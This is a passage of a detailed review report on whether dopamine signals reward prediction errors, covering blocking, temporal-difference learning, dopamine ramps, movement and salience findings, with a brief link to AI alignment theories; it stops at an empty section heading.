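# Challenges to the reward prediction error account of dopamine and what they mean for alignment theories

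## The textbook account of dopamine as a reward prediction error

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that a small population of neurons in the midbrain releases into many other parts of the brain. Neuroscientists have tied it to movement, motivation, learning and addiction. Since the 1990s, most research on its role in learning has centred on the idea that short bursts and dips in dopamine signal a reward prediction error (RPE), the difference between the reward an animal gets, or now expects, and what it expected a moment before. An event better than expected produces a burst, one worse than expected produces a dip, and one exactly as expected produces neither. On this view, the brain uses the error to correct its predictions of reward and to choose better actions. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, count the basic finding among the most replicated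 in neuroscience. They also think the field is probably heading towards heavily revising the theory or abandoning it.

### Dopamine neurons and the striatum

The dopamine neurons in question are in two neighbouring regions of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. They project mainly to the striatum, the main input region of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help to select actions. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* (Bech, Crochet and colleagues, 2023) outlines how the substantia nigra supplies the dorsal (upper) striatum, while the ventral tegmental area mainly supplies the ventral (lower) striatum, also called the nucleus accumbens. The tail of the striatum, at its rear, has its own dopamine supply.

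The cortex sends the striatum information about what the animal perceives and is doing. Striatal output then travels through the rest of the basal ganglia to motor centres in the brainstem and to the thalamus, which projects back to the cortex, completing a loop. Dopamine acts at the entrance to this loop, where cortical fibres meet striatal neurons. Bech and colleagues explain that when dopamine rises after an unexpected reward, it strengthens the cortical inputs that were active just beforehand onto one class of striatal neurons, which release movement from inhibition. If a thirsty mouse happens to lick after a tone and gets water, it becomes more likely to lick the next time it hears the tone.

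### Blocking and the Rescorla-Wagner rule

The idea that errors drive learning is older than the dopamine recordings. Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, reported experiments that ruled out a natural assumption about conditioning, that an animal links a signal to an outcome whenever the two occur close together in time. Hungry rats pressed a bar for food. Now and then a noise or a light came on for three minutes and ended in a half-second electric shock. Rats that had learned to fear the signal stopped pressing while it lasted, so Kamin measured fear by dividing the number of presses during the signal by the total number during the signal and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means the signal made no difference, and 0 means the rat stopped pressing altogether.

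One group had 16 trials in which the noise preceded the shock, then eight in which the noise and light came on together before the shock. When Kamin then presented the light alone, this group's median ratio was 0.45. Rats that had only the eight combined trials scored 0.05. Both groups had received eight pairings of light and shock, but only the second feared the light. A third group, which had 24 trials with the noise and none with the light, scored 0.44, so the first group had learned almost nothing about the light from the eight pairings, because earlier learning about the noise had blocked it.

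The rats did notice the light, although Kamin at first suspected that the noise absorbed their attention. On the first trial that combined the two, before any shock could arrive, the light disturbed the rats enough to raise the median ratio among 153 of them from 0.02 to 0.15. Kamin also found that he could undo the block by raising the current from 1 to 4 milliamperes just as the light joined the noise, which lowered the ratio for the light to 0.14. When the current was 4 milliamperes throughout, the ratio was 0.36 and the block stayed largely in place. The strength of the shock therefore could not explain why the block was undone, and Kamin concluded that animals learn from a shock only if it surprises them.

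Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned surprise into arithmetic in 1972. In their rule every cue has a weight, and the animal's prediction is the sum of the weights of all the cues present. After the outcome, the weight of each cue that was present changes by

Δw = η(r − r̂)

where r is the outcome, r̂ the prediction and η a learning rate between 0 and 1. The textbook chapter *Learning to predict*, from Samuel Gershman's laboratory at Harvard, works blocking through in these terms. After the first phase the noise has a weight of about 1. Noise and light together therefore predict 1 + 0 = 1, the outcome is 1, the error is zero, and the light's weight stays where it was. Double the outcome and the error is 1, so the light gains weight after all. The rule also covers a stranger case. Train two cues separately until each has a weight of 1, then present both with the usual single reward. The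 prediction is now 2, the error is −1, and both weights fall, even though reward has followed the cues every time. Animals do respond less to each cue after this treatment, an effect that psychologists call over-expectation.

Some researchers doubt that a blocked animal has failed to learn. In *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, Nasser, Calu and colleagues (2017) describe the comparator hypothesis, in which the animal does learn about the second cue but responds weakly to it because the first cue is much stronger. In some experiments, extinguishing the response to the first cue restored the response to the second. When Kamin tried this with his rats, the blocking remained. The evidence is still mixed. The question matters for dopamine because a weak dopamine response to a blocked cue could reflect the comparison with the first cue rather than a lack of learning.

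The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats each trial as a single event and ignores the order of stimuli within it. Suppose an animal learns that a light predicts food, and then hears a tone followed by the light, with no food. Animals in this situation start to respond to the tone. The rule cannot explain this, because those trials ended without food.

### Temporal-difference learning

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, two computer scientists, removed that limitation in the 1980s with temporal-difference (TD) learning, an algorithm that learns to predict future reward by comparing successive predictions with each other. It cuts the trial into moments, or states, and keeps an estimate of the value of each. Value here means the expected discounted sum of future reward from that state:

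V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. No animal can wait for all its future rewards before it corrects an estimate, but it need not. If the estimates are right, the value of a state equals the reward received there plus the discounted value of the next state, at least on average. Any mismatch is an error that the learner can compute one step later:

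δ = r + γV(next state) − V(state)

The learner then corrects the state it has just left, with α as the learning rate:

V(state) ← V(state) + αδ

The temporal-difference rule reduces to the Rescorla-Wagner rule when γ is 0. With γ above 0, an increase in expected reward has the same effect as a reward, which is how the tone gains value from the light.

A small example shows the consequence that made the theory famous. A monkey sees a light and, after a delay, gets juice worth 1. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 1. For simplicity, the time before the light keeps a value of 0, because the light comes without warning. Each trial has three errors. When the light comes on, the error is V(light) − 0. When the delay begins, it is V(delay) − V(light). When the juice arrives and the trial ends, it is 1 − V(delay).

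On the first trial both values are 0, so the only error is 1, at the juice, and half of it is added to V(delay). On the second trial the juice is half expected, so its error drops to 0.5. The value now also rises from 0 to 0.5 between the light and the delay. This rise is a positive error of 0.5, and half of it is added to V(light). On the third trial the light produces an error for the first time.

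| Trial | Error at light | Error at start of delay | Error at juice | V(light) afterwards | V(delay) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.688 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 0.688 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.813 | 0.969 |
| After many | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The errors in each row add up to 1 (apart from rounding). In this example, learning moves the error earlier, from the juice to the light, without shrinking the total. The error stops at the light because nothing earlier predicts the light. If the juice fails to come after long training, the error at the moment it was due is 0 − 1 = −1.

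A real delay lasts many moments, and the learner needs some way to tell them apart. The usual solution, called the complete serial compound, gives each cue a series of internal signals, one for each time step after its onset, each with its own weight. This works on a computer, but *Learning to predict* lists reasons to doubt that brains do it. When an animal trained with one delay is tested with a longer one, its responding tails off gradually, whereas the compound's prediction drops abruptly once the usual time has passed. Dopamine neurons also fire more to a predicted reward after a long delay than after a short one, but with enough training the compound predicts no difference. Overlapping signals that grow broader and less precise with time fit both findings better, and neurons in many brain areas behave roughly this way.

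### The monkey recordings

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviewed Wolfram Schultz's recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys alongside the TD equations. Schultz had been making these recordings for more than a decade. In the main task, a monkey learned to touch a lever after a small light came on, and received a drop of fruit juice for doing so.

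Before training, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, once the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, the burst came after the light instead of after the juice. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell below its resting rate when the juice should have come. This dip is the most informative of the three responses because it came more than a second after the light with no external event to trigger it, so the brain must have kept track of when the juice was due. The burst after the juice matches the first row of the table, the burst after the light matches the last row, and the dip matches the −1 for missing juice.

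Each kind of response appeared in 55 to 80 percent of the neurons, so the match with TD never held for every dopamine neuron. Dudhabhate and Costa read this as an early sign of the diversity that later recordings found.

A further test, mentioned only in the paper's notes, delivered the juice half a second early or late. In both cases the juice produced a burst again, as expected if the neurons register when a reward arrives as well as whether it does. Late juice also left a dip at the usual time, but early juice did not. The simplest TD model predicts a dip in both cases, because the light starts a clock and nothing stops it. To fit the result, the model needs the added assumption that early juice resets the clock.

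Later experiments tested the account more strictly. In 2001 Pascale Waelti and colleagues ran a blocking experiment on monkeys while recording dopamine neurons. According to Nasser and colleagues, the neurons responded strongly to a control cue and not at all to the blocked cue, although both had come before the same juice. In 2005 Hannah Bayer and Paul Glimcher tested whether the responses fit the RPE calculation. If the neurons compute an RPE, their response to a reward should rise with that reward and fall with a weighted average of earlier ones, with weights that shrink exponentially into the past. *Learning to predict* reports that the weights did shrink this way. Neir Eshel and colleagues showed in 2015 that expectation lowers the response by subtraction, as the formula for δ requires, rather than by division. In 2022 Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues observed the response shift gradually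 from reward to cue, as the middle column of the table illustrates.

The dopamine response to a fully predicted reward disappears in monkeys, but some of it usually remains in mice. Bech and colleagues suggest that mice may keep time less precisely or may have had less training, either of which would leave them somewhat surprised by the reward. That is plausible, but supporters of the theory can always find an explanation of this kind.

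### Actor and critic

The learner described so far only predicts. To act well, it must also work out which earlier events or actions an outcome should strengthen, a problem computer scientists call credit assignment. Schultz and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a rat in a maze. The rat may not discover a wrong turn until it reaches a dead end many steps later, after making several other choices.

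The actor-critic design splits the problem between a critic, which learns the value of each state, and an actor, which holds the policy, a mapping from states to actions. *Tamping Ramping* describes the TD error as the critic's criticism of what the actor did. If a junction in the maze leads right to food worth 1 and left to nothing, and the rat has so far turned each way equally often, the critic values the junction at 0.5. A right turn takes the rat to a place worth 1, so δ is +0.5, and the actor becomes more likely to turn right there. A left turn gives a δ of −0.5 and makes the actor less likely to turn left. The error arrives at the junction, long before the rat reaches the food or the dead end. As right turns become more frequent, the critic's estimate climbs towards 1, the errors for right turns shrink, and the actor stops changing.

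The actor and the critic learn from the same error signal, and dopamine looked like a good candidate for it. The ventral and dorsal striatum get their dopamine from largely separate groups of neurons, but in the early monkey recordings different dopamine neurons responded in much the same way, as if they all carried the same signal. The most common mapping makes the ventral striatum the critic and the dorsal striatum the actor. *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* traces this proposal to evidence that the dorsal part supports the selection of actions and the ventral part the association of stimuli with outcomes. *Learning Reward Uncertainty in the Basal Ganglia* instead places the critic in small islands of striatal tissue called patches, and the actor in the matrix around them.

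### Six claims that can fail separately

This report calls these claims, taken together, the textbook account. Disputes about it are often confused because the two sides have different claims in mind. In The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*, the neuroscientist Vijay Namboodiri, who has proposed a rival model, complains that an RPE model with suitable inputs could fit any data. Joe Paton, who directs the Champalimaud Neuroscience Programme in Lisbon, answers that Namboodiri's experiments may have refuted one version of the model but not the whole class. Separating the claims makes it easier to judge who is right.

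1. Phasic dopamine, meaning brief rises and dips that last from a fraction of a second to a few seconds, tracks RPE. This is a claim about correlation. It could be true even if no part of the brain learned anything from the signal.
2. The signal is one number, and dopamine neurons broadcast it widely. Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, still wrote that they "emit a global reward signal to striatum and frontal cortex". The 1997 paper had already seen a drawback: an animal that receives a single number cannot tell which stimulus was responsible, and may learn to approach food when it is thirsty. If different regions receive different signals this claim is false, though RPE might survive in one of them.
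3. Dopamine causes learning. The proposed mechanism is a change in the synapses from cortex to striatum, which requires activity in the cortical neuron, activity in the striatal neuron and a change in dopamine at about the same time. If dopamine only spurred the animal on in the moment, it could track RPE perfectly and teach nothing.
4. What dopamine teaches is value. It might instead teach that one event follows another, whether or not either is worth anything, or strengthen an action regardless of what the action brings.
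5. The algorithm is TD. Other rules also learn from surprise about reward. TD adds the comparison of successive predictions, and in practice it needs some account of how the brain represents the passage of time.
6. The ventral striatum is the critic and the dorsal striatum the actor. This is the easiest of the six to give up, since the same algorithm could run in other tissue.

### How researchers measure and manipulate dopamine

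Researchers can test the first two claims fairly directly with recordings, but to test the third they must change dopamine and see whether learning changes. The classic recordings used electrodes, fine wires that pick up the electrical impulses of a neuron close to the tip. Electrodes are accurate to about a millisecond but cover only a few cells at a time, and in the early monkey work researchers had to infer from indirect signs that a cell was a dopamine neuron. They can now check this in mice. Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard gave dopamine neurons a light-sensitive protein, flashed light into the midbrain, and classified a neuron as dopaminergic if it fired promptly at each flash. The neurons identified this way showed RPE-like responses.

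Fluorescent sensors measure dopamine where it arrives, which may not match how the dopamine neurons fired. Researchers use a virus to make cells in the striatum produce an engineered protein that glows more brightly when dopamine binds to it, and an optical fibre picks up the glow. Tommaso Patriarchi and colleagues introduced a widely used family of these sensors in 2018. The sensors pool the output of many axons and measure relative changes more reliably than absolute amounts.

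The main tool for manipulating dopamine neurons is optogenetics. Nasser and colleagues describe the standard method, which uses animals bred so that only their dopamine-producing cells respond to a particular virus. The virus delivers the gene for a light-sensitive protein. One such protein, channelrhodopsin, makes the neurons fire when light reaches them, and another, halorhodopsin, silences them. An experimenter can add a burst when a reward is expected, or remove one when a reward is surprising. The timing is precise, but researchers have to address in each experiment whether the artificial burst resembles a natural one in size and in which neurons take part.

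Two theories of how AI systems might acquire values borrow from this account of the brain. In shard theory, reinforcement builds up many influences on decisions, each active in particular contexts. In the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's model of brain-like AI, circuits that are mostly innate train the parts of the brain that learn.

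## Recordings that look like value, motivation or movement

The classic evidence that phasic dopamine tracks RPE comes from tasks in which a brief cue precedes a brief reward and little happens in between. But when an animal has to travel to its reward, dopamine often climbs gradually for several seconds until the animal arrives, a pattern called a dopamine ramp. The ramp looks more like value than like an error, which led some researchers to conclude that dopamine signals how worthwhile the animal's current course is.

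### Why a predicted reward should produce no ramp

Suppose a rat knows a corridor with juice worth 1 at the far end, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The rat values the last position at 1, the position one step back at 0.9, and the three before that at 0.81, 0.73 and 0.66. Value climbs all the way to the juice, but the TD error is 0 at every step because each value already equals the discounted value of the next position. Two steps from the juice, for example, the error is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0. Learning would shrink any error that remained, except at the start of the run, which the rat does not expect.

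### Ramps in mazes

For *Prolonged dopamine signalling in striatum signals proximity and value of distant rewards* (2013), Howe, Tierney and colleagues trained nine rats to run through a T-shaped maze and turn left or right according to a tone. A correct turn earned chocolate milk. The researchers measured dopamine with voltammetry. They varied the voltage on a carbon fibre in the striatum ten times a second, and the resulting current showed how much dopamine was nearby. They found few isolated bursts at the tone or the goal. Instead, dopamine ramped up from the start of the run until just after the rat reached the goal, in 75 percent of sessions in the ventral striatum and 42 percent in the dorsal striatum.

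The rats took different amounts of time to finish, so Howe and colleagues could check whether the ramp followed time or distance. A signal that tracked elapsed time would peak higher on slow runs, but across 2,273 trials the peak did not correlate with how long the run took or with running speed. Dopamine did rise higher on the way to the larger of two rewards, and when the researchers swapped the rewards, the difference reversed, sometimes within a few trials. In a longer maze, the ramp stretched out and ended at nearly the same height, as if it measured the fraction of the route completed.

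Incomplete learning does not easily explain the ramps, which did not shrink as the rats improved over 15 to 35 days of recording in each animal. The rats turned the right way on only 65 percent of trials, but the resulting uncertainty about the reward does not explain the ramps either. In the simple model, it scales down every value in the corridor by the same factor and leaves the errors at zero.

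### Dopamine and the willingness to work

Joshua Berke's laboratory made the fullest case that dopamine signals value. Its rats chose between a left and a right port, each of which delivered a sugar pellet with its own probability, and the probabilities changed without warning. A light came on when a rat could start a trial. The rats started sooner when more of their recent trials had produced a pellet, so the researchers could measure motivation separately from the choice of port.

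Berke's laboratory reported in 2016 that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rose and fell with the rate of reward from minute to minute. Within trials, dopamine matched the value in a reinforcement learning model better than the model's RPE, in every rat. Because voltammetry drifts, researchers usually plot dopamine relative to its level just before the trial. Plotted this way, the burst after a reward looks larger when rewards have been rare. The peak could be higher, as expected if dopamine signals RPE, or the starting level could be lower, as expected if it signals value. To distinguish these possibilities, the laboratory compared pairs of rewarded trials a few seconds apart. After a surprising first reward, the starting level was higher on the second trial, while the peak stayed about the same.

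The laboratory also used light to trigger half-second bursts of dopamine. A burst at the outcome made the rat more likely to repeat its last choice. A burst when the cue light signaled that the rat could start had no effect on later choices, but it cut the typical delay before starting from 2.64 to 2.16 seconds if the rat was not already waiting at the ports. These results suggest that dopamine can affect both learning and motivation, depending on when it is released.

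In *Dissociable dopamine dynamics for learning and motivation*, Mohebi, Pettibone and colleagues (2019) found value-like patterns in dopamine release that were missing from the firing of dopamine neurons, though the two might be expected to match. In the same task, they recorded 27 neurons in the ventral tegmental area, identified as dopaminergic by their response to light, and measured release in the accumbens with a fluorescent sensor. Cues that signalled a reward increased both firing and release, and the increase was larger when rewards had been rare, as RPE predicts. But release, unlike firing, also rose as the rats approached a port and was higher early in a trial if recent trials had often been rewarded.

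Mohebi and colleagues concluded that bursts of firing promote learning, while mechanisms inside the accumbens adjust dopamine release to drive motivation. This is anatomically plausible because other cells can make axons release dopamine without any impulse from the midbrain. In a later paper from the same laboratory, *Accumbens cholinergic interneurons dynamically promote dopamine release and enable motivation*, Mohebi, Collins and colleagues (2023) named striatal neurons that release acetylcholine as one candidate. In the earlier study, Mohebi and colleagues could not rule out that dopamine neurons they had not recorded carried the missing value signal.

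In their survey of other regions, dopamine followed the reward rate in the core of the accumbens and in one part of the frontal cortex, but not in the accumbens shell or the sampled part of the dorsal striatum. This fits poorly with the second claim of the textbook account, that dopamine is a single broadcast signal.

### How an error can ramp

In 2014 Samuel Gershman pointed out that a TD error can also ramp, depending on how value rises towards the goal. The table compares three ways value could rise along the corridor, all with γ = 0.9. Each error is 0.9 times the next value, minus the current value.

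| Steps from juice | Value on a straight line | Error | Value shrinks by 10% per step back | Error | Value shrinks by 40% per step back | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The error falls when value rises in a straight line, is zero when value curves upwards exactly as fast as discounting requires, and ramps up only when value curves more steeply than that. A convex value function therefore doesn't always produce a ramp, as the second case shows, although researchers often summarise the result as if it did.

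A ramp alone therefore does not show whether the signal is value or error. Kim, Malik and colleagues (2019) found a way to separate the two in *A unified framework for dopamine signals across timescales*, published in Cell in 2020. They placed mice on a wheel with their heads fixed in place, facing screens that showed a corridor moving past at constant speed, with a drop of water at the end. The mice did not have to run. Because the corridor was virtual, the researchers could change a mouse's position in it at will.

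In one experiment, researchers teleported the mouse forward to the same spot from either a short or a long distance away. Suppose the mouse jumps from four steps away to one step away, and its values are those in the right-hand columns. A value signal would jump to 0.60, regardless of the distance teleported, and then keep rising to its maximum at the goal. The prediction error would be 0.9 × 0.60 − 0.13 = 0.41, a brief burst larger than any point on the ordinary ramp. A jump from three steps away would give an error of 0.32.

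Teleporting the mice produced bursts in the dopamine signal. The peak was 2.25 times as high as the top of the ordinary ramp after a long teleport, and 1.35 times as high after a short one. When Kim and colleagues froze the corridor for five seconds, the signal fell to baseline, then jumped when movement resumed. Teleports of equal length produced larger bursts nearer the goal, so value appeared to rise more steeply close to it. The ramp rose higher when the corridor moved at double speed and stayed lower at half speed. This effect of speed is hard to explain if the signal is value, because the goal is worth the same at any speed. A prediction error depends on how quickly value changes, which increases with speed.

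The bursts were larger when the reward was larger and absent in mice that had not learned to expect a reward in the corridor, so surprise at the sight of a jump could not explain them. A bar sliding down a screen towards a reward point also caused ramps, even though it involved no navigation.

Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in the calcium activity of dopamine axons, in the activity of the cell bodies and in dopamine release. Of 18 neurons they tested individually, 14 responded to the teleport, whether their firing ramped up or down on ordinary trials. The average ramp in firing was only about 1.9 extra impulses per second, but calcium indicators respond slowly and exaggerate gradual changes. Kim's group argues that, with the same kind of blurring, the firing Mohebi and colleagues recorded can account for the release Mohebi's group saw over seconds, but accepts that firing and release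 differ over minutes.

Error describes the ramps in this virtual corridor much better than value does. The two fitted ordinary trials equally well, and error fitted better only when the researchers manipulated the corridor. This result is hard to apply to the mazes. When a rat paused on its way to the milk, dopamine stayed up or dipped slightly, and running speed made no clear difference to the ramp. In the virtual corridor, both a pause and a change of speed affected dopamine. A rat that stops by choice knows it can carry on, while a mouse facing a frozen screen may conclude that the trial is over, in which case value would collapse too. That could explain why pauses had different effects in the two settings, but not why speed did.

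The experiments also do not show how the striatum uses the dopamine signal. Cells that added up errors over time could recover value from them, so even a pure error signal might motivate the animal.

### Why the error does not disappear

The steep values that produce a ramp should not last under TD learning. Every position in the right-hand columns has a positive error, so learning should raise its value until the ramp vanishes. Kim and colleagues did not model this correction. Several theorists have proposed reasons why it might fail, including gradual forgetting of values and the animal's uncertainty about where it is. *Tamping Ramping* considers uncertainty about action instead. It describes an experiment by Roitman and colleagues in which rats chose when to press a lever for sugar. Dopamine began to rise shortly before the press, even when the rat had waited more than five seconds. On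 the TD account, the rat's decision to press gives its prediction system new information that the reward is about to come.

Priestley and Akam (2026), in *Dopamine ramps as a normative consequence of dual-process control*, offer a different explanation, in which one part of the brain teaches another. Their model has two sources of value. Cached values are the ones that ordinary TD learning stores in the striatum, and they change slowly. Inferred values come from an internal map, perhaps in the frontal cortex, and change almost at once when the animal discovers where the reward is. The error compares a mixture of both with the cached value alone:

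δ = r + γ[½V(inferred, next) + ½V(cached, next)] − V(cached, now)

The imbalance arises because the error exists to correct the cached value. The animal should therefore compare that value with its best estimate, whatever the source.

If the map in the corridor example already supplies the correct values while the cached ones are all 0, the error four steps from the juice is 0.9 × ½ × 0.73 = 0.33. On the following steps it rises to 0.36, 0.41 and 0.45. This ramp flattens and disappears as the cached values catch up with the map's. In simulations, cached values became accurate sooner under this rule than under ordinary TD learning. Learning was slower when the inferred values were included on both sides of the comparison than when they were left out.

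Other evidence supports the idea that dopamine reflects inferred value. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, trained rats to expect food after a cue and then let them eat their fill. The cue immediately triggered less dopamine release, before the rats could learn that it now led to food they did not want. In mazes, a reward at a goal changes the dopamine ramp on the rat's next approach, even if the rat takes a different route. A plain TD learner would have to update the values along that route one position at a time.

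The model's central prediction is that ramps fade in a stable environment, but the findings conflict. Guru and colleagues saw ramps diminish over extensive training in mice that ran between two rewards. *Dynamic mesolimbic dopamine signaling during action sequence learning and expectation violation* reports that in rats performing a sequence of actions for food, dopamine stopped rising during the sequence after overtraining. It rose again when the reward was unexpectedly larger, though not when only its taste was different. But the ramps in Howe's mazes lasted for weeks, and those in the virtual corridor grew over days of training. *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal phasic and ramping reward prediction error during goal-directed navigation* also reports ramps that grew over days, in another virtual-reality experiment. Priestley and Akam can answer that cached values update very slowly. That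 is possible, but the prediction is hard to refute unless they specify how slowly.

In their published comments, eLife's reviewers liked the idea in Priestley and Akam's paper but raised related doubts. Two noted that standard TD already fits the teleport results, so those results do not favour the new model. One asked why inferred values update 50 times faster than cached ones in most simulations but only ten times faster in another. The same reviewer pointed to recent evidence that dopamine neurons compare a signal from the striatum with a delayed copy of that signal. If so, an extra input from the frontal cortex could push the cached values too high, because nothing would subtract it a moment later.

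In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, mice ran down a virtual hallway for sugar water, with either short or long waits between trials. They ran towards the reward about equally fast in both conditions, but dopamine ramped only when the waits were short. Neither standard TD nor the dual-process model obviously explains this difference.

### Dopamine and movement

Value and error both concern reward. A more radical possibility is that much of the supposed reward signal reflects movement. Wang and Tsien (2011), in *Conjunctive Processing of Locomotor Signals by the Ventral Tegmental Area Neuronal Population*, found that probable dopamine neurons in mice fired bursts when the animals started and stopped moving of their own accord, as in wheel running. (The tail of the striatum receives a movement signal of its own, with a different explanation.)

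Dopamine activity tied to movement could even look like the shift of the dopamine response from reward to cue. In *The timing of action determines reward prediction signals in identified midbrain dopamine neurons*, Coddington and Dudman (2018) recorded dopamine neurons while untrained mice learned that a cue predicted a reward. The response had two components, one tied to the cue and one to the start of a movement. As the mice learned, they began to move at a more consistent time after the cue, so the two components lined up and summed to a signal that looked like an RPE. Both components grew with the expectation of reward, so the finding changes the explanation of how the signal arises more than it challenges the claim that the signal concerns reward.

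Researchers usually fix a mouse's head in place and film it or count its licks, so most experiments could not have detected the mouse pushing against the apparatus. *A Head-Fixation System for Continuous Monitoring of Force Generated During Behavior* (2020) describes a device that measures this force. Two well-trained mice pushed weakly after a tone and strongly after the sugar water that followed. When the researchers sorted trials by the moment the push began, activity in ventral tegmental area neurons often tracked the push closely, a relationship that averaging across trials would have hidden.

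In *Dopamine dynamics during stimulus-reward learning in mice can be explained by performance*, Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues (2025) used such measurements to challenge the RPE account. They found that one group of dopamine neurons fired when mice exerted force forward and another when they exerted force backward, during both spontaneous and trained movements. According to Bakhurin and colleagues, force and licking fully account for the dopamine changes that others attribute to RPE when the size or probability of a reward varies or the reward is omitted. Using light to alter the neurons' activity immediately changed the mice's movements but did not change their learning. They conclude that dopamine adjusts the strength, direction and timing of motivated behaviour.

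The finding that force predicts firing is a serious problem for dopamine recordings made without measuring force, but it is weaker evidence that RPE is absent. A mouse that gets more water than it expected will probably push harder and lick more, and one that gets none may pull back. If force follows surprise closely enough, a statistical model that includes force will show no additional effect of surprise, even if surprise caused both the firing and the push. Force can also confound evidence for RPE. Kim and colleagues showed that their ramps followed the speed of the corridor and not the speed of the mouse, which rules out running as the explanation. But the movements they tracked were licking and running, and a mouse might also push when it suddenly finds itself near water.

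Experiments that manipulate dopamine can help distinguish between these accounts, and not all of them support the performance account. Haixin Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that sub-second changes in striatal dopamine were neither necessary nor sufficient to set the vigour of forelimb movements that mice were already making. This fits the stimulation experiment from Berke's laboratory, where a burst of dopamine made rats more likely to set off but did not make them travel faster. Dopamine may influence the decision to begin an action while having little moment-to-moment control over how forcefully the animal carries it out. Liu's result is harder to reconcile with the claim that dopamine continuously sets the strength of movement, unless the neurons that Bakhurin and colleagues studied act through another part of the striatum.

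### How much the error account can absorb

*Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond* (2024) is by Gershman, Assad and colleagues, including Naoshige Uchida, whose laboratory ran the teleport experiments. They concede that the original RPE theory is probably too simple and does not explain everything that phasic dopamine does in behaving animals. They argue that prediction errors can still explain dopamine ramps, responses to sensory and motor features, and dopamine's influence on the choice of actions, provided theorists modify and generalise the concept to suit the problem the brain is solving. They also acknowledge that other findings seem to need a fundamentally different explanation.

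This defence keeps the idea of prediction error but gives up much of what made the textbook account specific. An error about movement, for instance, is a prediction error but has nothing to do with reward. The defence is stronger for ramps, because the ordinary TD equation predicted in advance how a teleport and a change of speed would affect them, and the value account predicted something different.

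## Recordings of salience, novelty and differences between dopamine neurons

Many dopamine neurons respond to different events from one another, which conflicts with the textbook claim that they all broadcast a single RPE. Some fire at unpleasant events, some at anything new, and some according to where the animal is or how fast it is moving. If each neuron carries part of the RPE, the striatum might still receive the whole of it, but if some neurons signal something unrelated to reward, the textbook account is wrong about those neurons.

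### Neurons that respond to good and bad events

A surprise puff of air in the face is worse than expected, so RPE predicts that dopamine neurons will fire less. They should fire more if they signal salience, which is how much an event commands attention, whether it is good, bad or merely new. Matsumoto and Hikosaka tested these predictions in two monkeys in *Two types of dopamine neuron distinctly convey positive and negative motivational signals* (2009). In one block of trials, three visual cues signalled a 100, 50 or 0 percent chance of apple juice. In another block, three cues signalled the same chances of an air puff. The researchers recorded 103 neurons whose electrical properties marked them as probably dopaminergic.

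| Event | Neurons that fired more | Neurons that fired less | No clear change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue for a certain air puff | 38 | 24 | 41 |
| Air puff without a cue | 11 | 47 | 45 |

The 24 neurons that fired less at the air-puff cue responded as if every cue lay on one scale from good to bad. The 38 neurons that fired more at that cue responded most strongly to the cues that made juice or an air puff most certain. These 38 tended to lie higher and further to the side in the substantia nigra, in the part that projects mainly to the dorsal striatum. The neurons that fired less lay lower and nearer the midline, some in the ventral tegmental area.

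Bromberg-Martin, Matsumoto and Hikosaka (2010), in *Dopamine in motivational control*, proposed a general division of dopamine neurons into value-coding and salience-coding types. Value-coding neurons signal a full prediction error, including a dip when expected juice fails to arrive. Salience-coding neurons respond when an important event happens but not when an expected one fails to happen, so they could not correct a prediction that was too high. They might instead help the animal turn towards important events. In the 2009 experiment, their response to a cue correlated with how quickly the monkey looked at it.

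Most neurons of both types also produce a fast alerting response to surprising sights and sounds. In cats, an unexpected click triggered a burst of firing while the animal rested quietly but not while it was eating or hunting a rat. One explanation consistent with RPE is that a stimulus might signal a reward during the fraction of a second before the brain identifies it. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues doubt that this explanation is sufficient, because the cue that started each trial could trigger an equally strong response in blocks that offered only air puffs.

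Critics argued that salience coding was rarer than this division implied. Schultz's 2010 review, *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, collected studies of awake animals in which unpleasant stimuli excited 11 to 29 percent of dopamine neurons. For cues that predicted an air puff, the share was 11 and 13 percent in two other studies, compared with 37 percent in Matsumoto and Hikosaka's. In *Convergent Processing of Both Positive and Negative Motivational Signals*, Wang and Tsien (2011) dropped and shook mice and found that about a quarter of probable dopamine neurons fired more, while most stopped firing and then rebounded.

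*Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond*, a 2020 review, raises two more doubts. Some researchers attribute the excitation to the physical force of the stimulus rather than its unpleasantness, and in one study the neurons that fired at unpleasant stimuli were not dopaminergic. Force could explain a response to the air puff itself, but not why a cue on a screen excites a neuron more when an air puff is more likely to follow. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues also cite neurons in anaesthetised rats that fired at shocks to the feet and that chemical labelling confirmed as dopaminergic. Some dopamine neurons therefore do respond to bad events, though probably a minority.

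### Novelty and perceived salience in the accumbens

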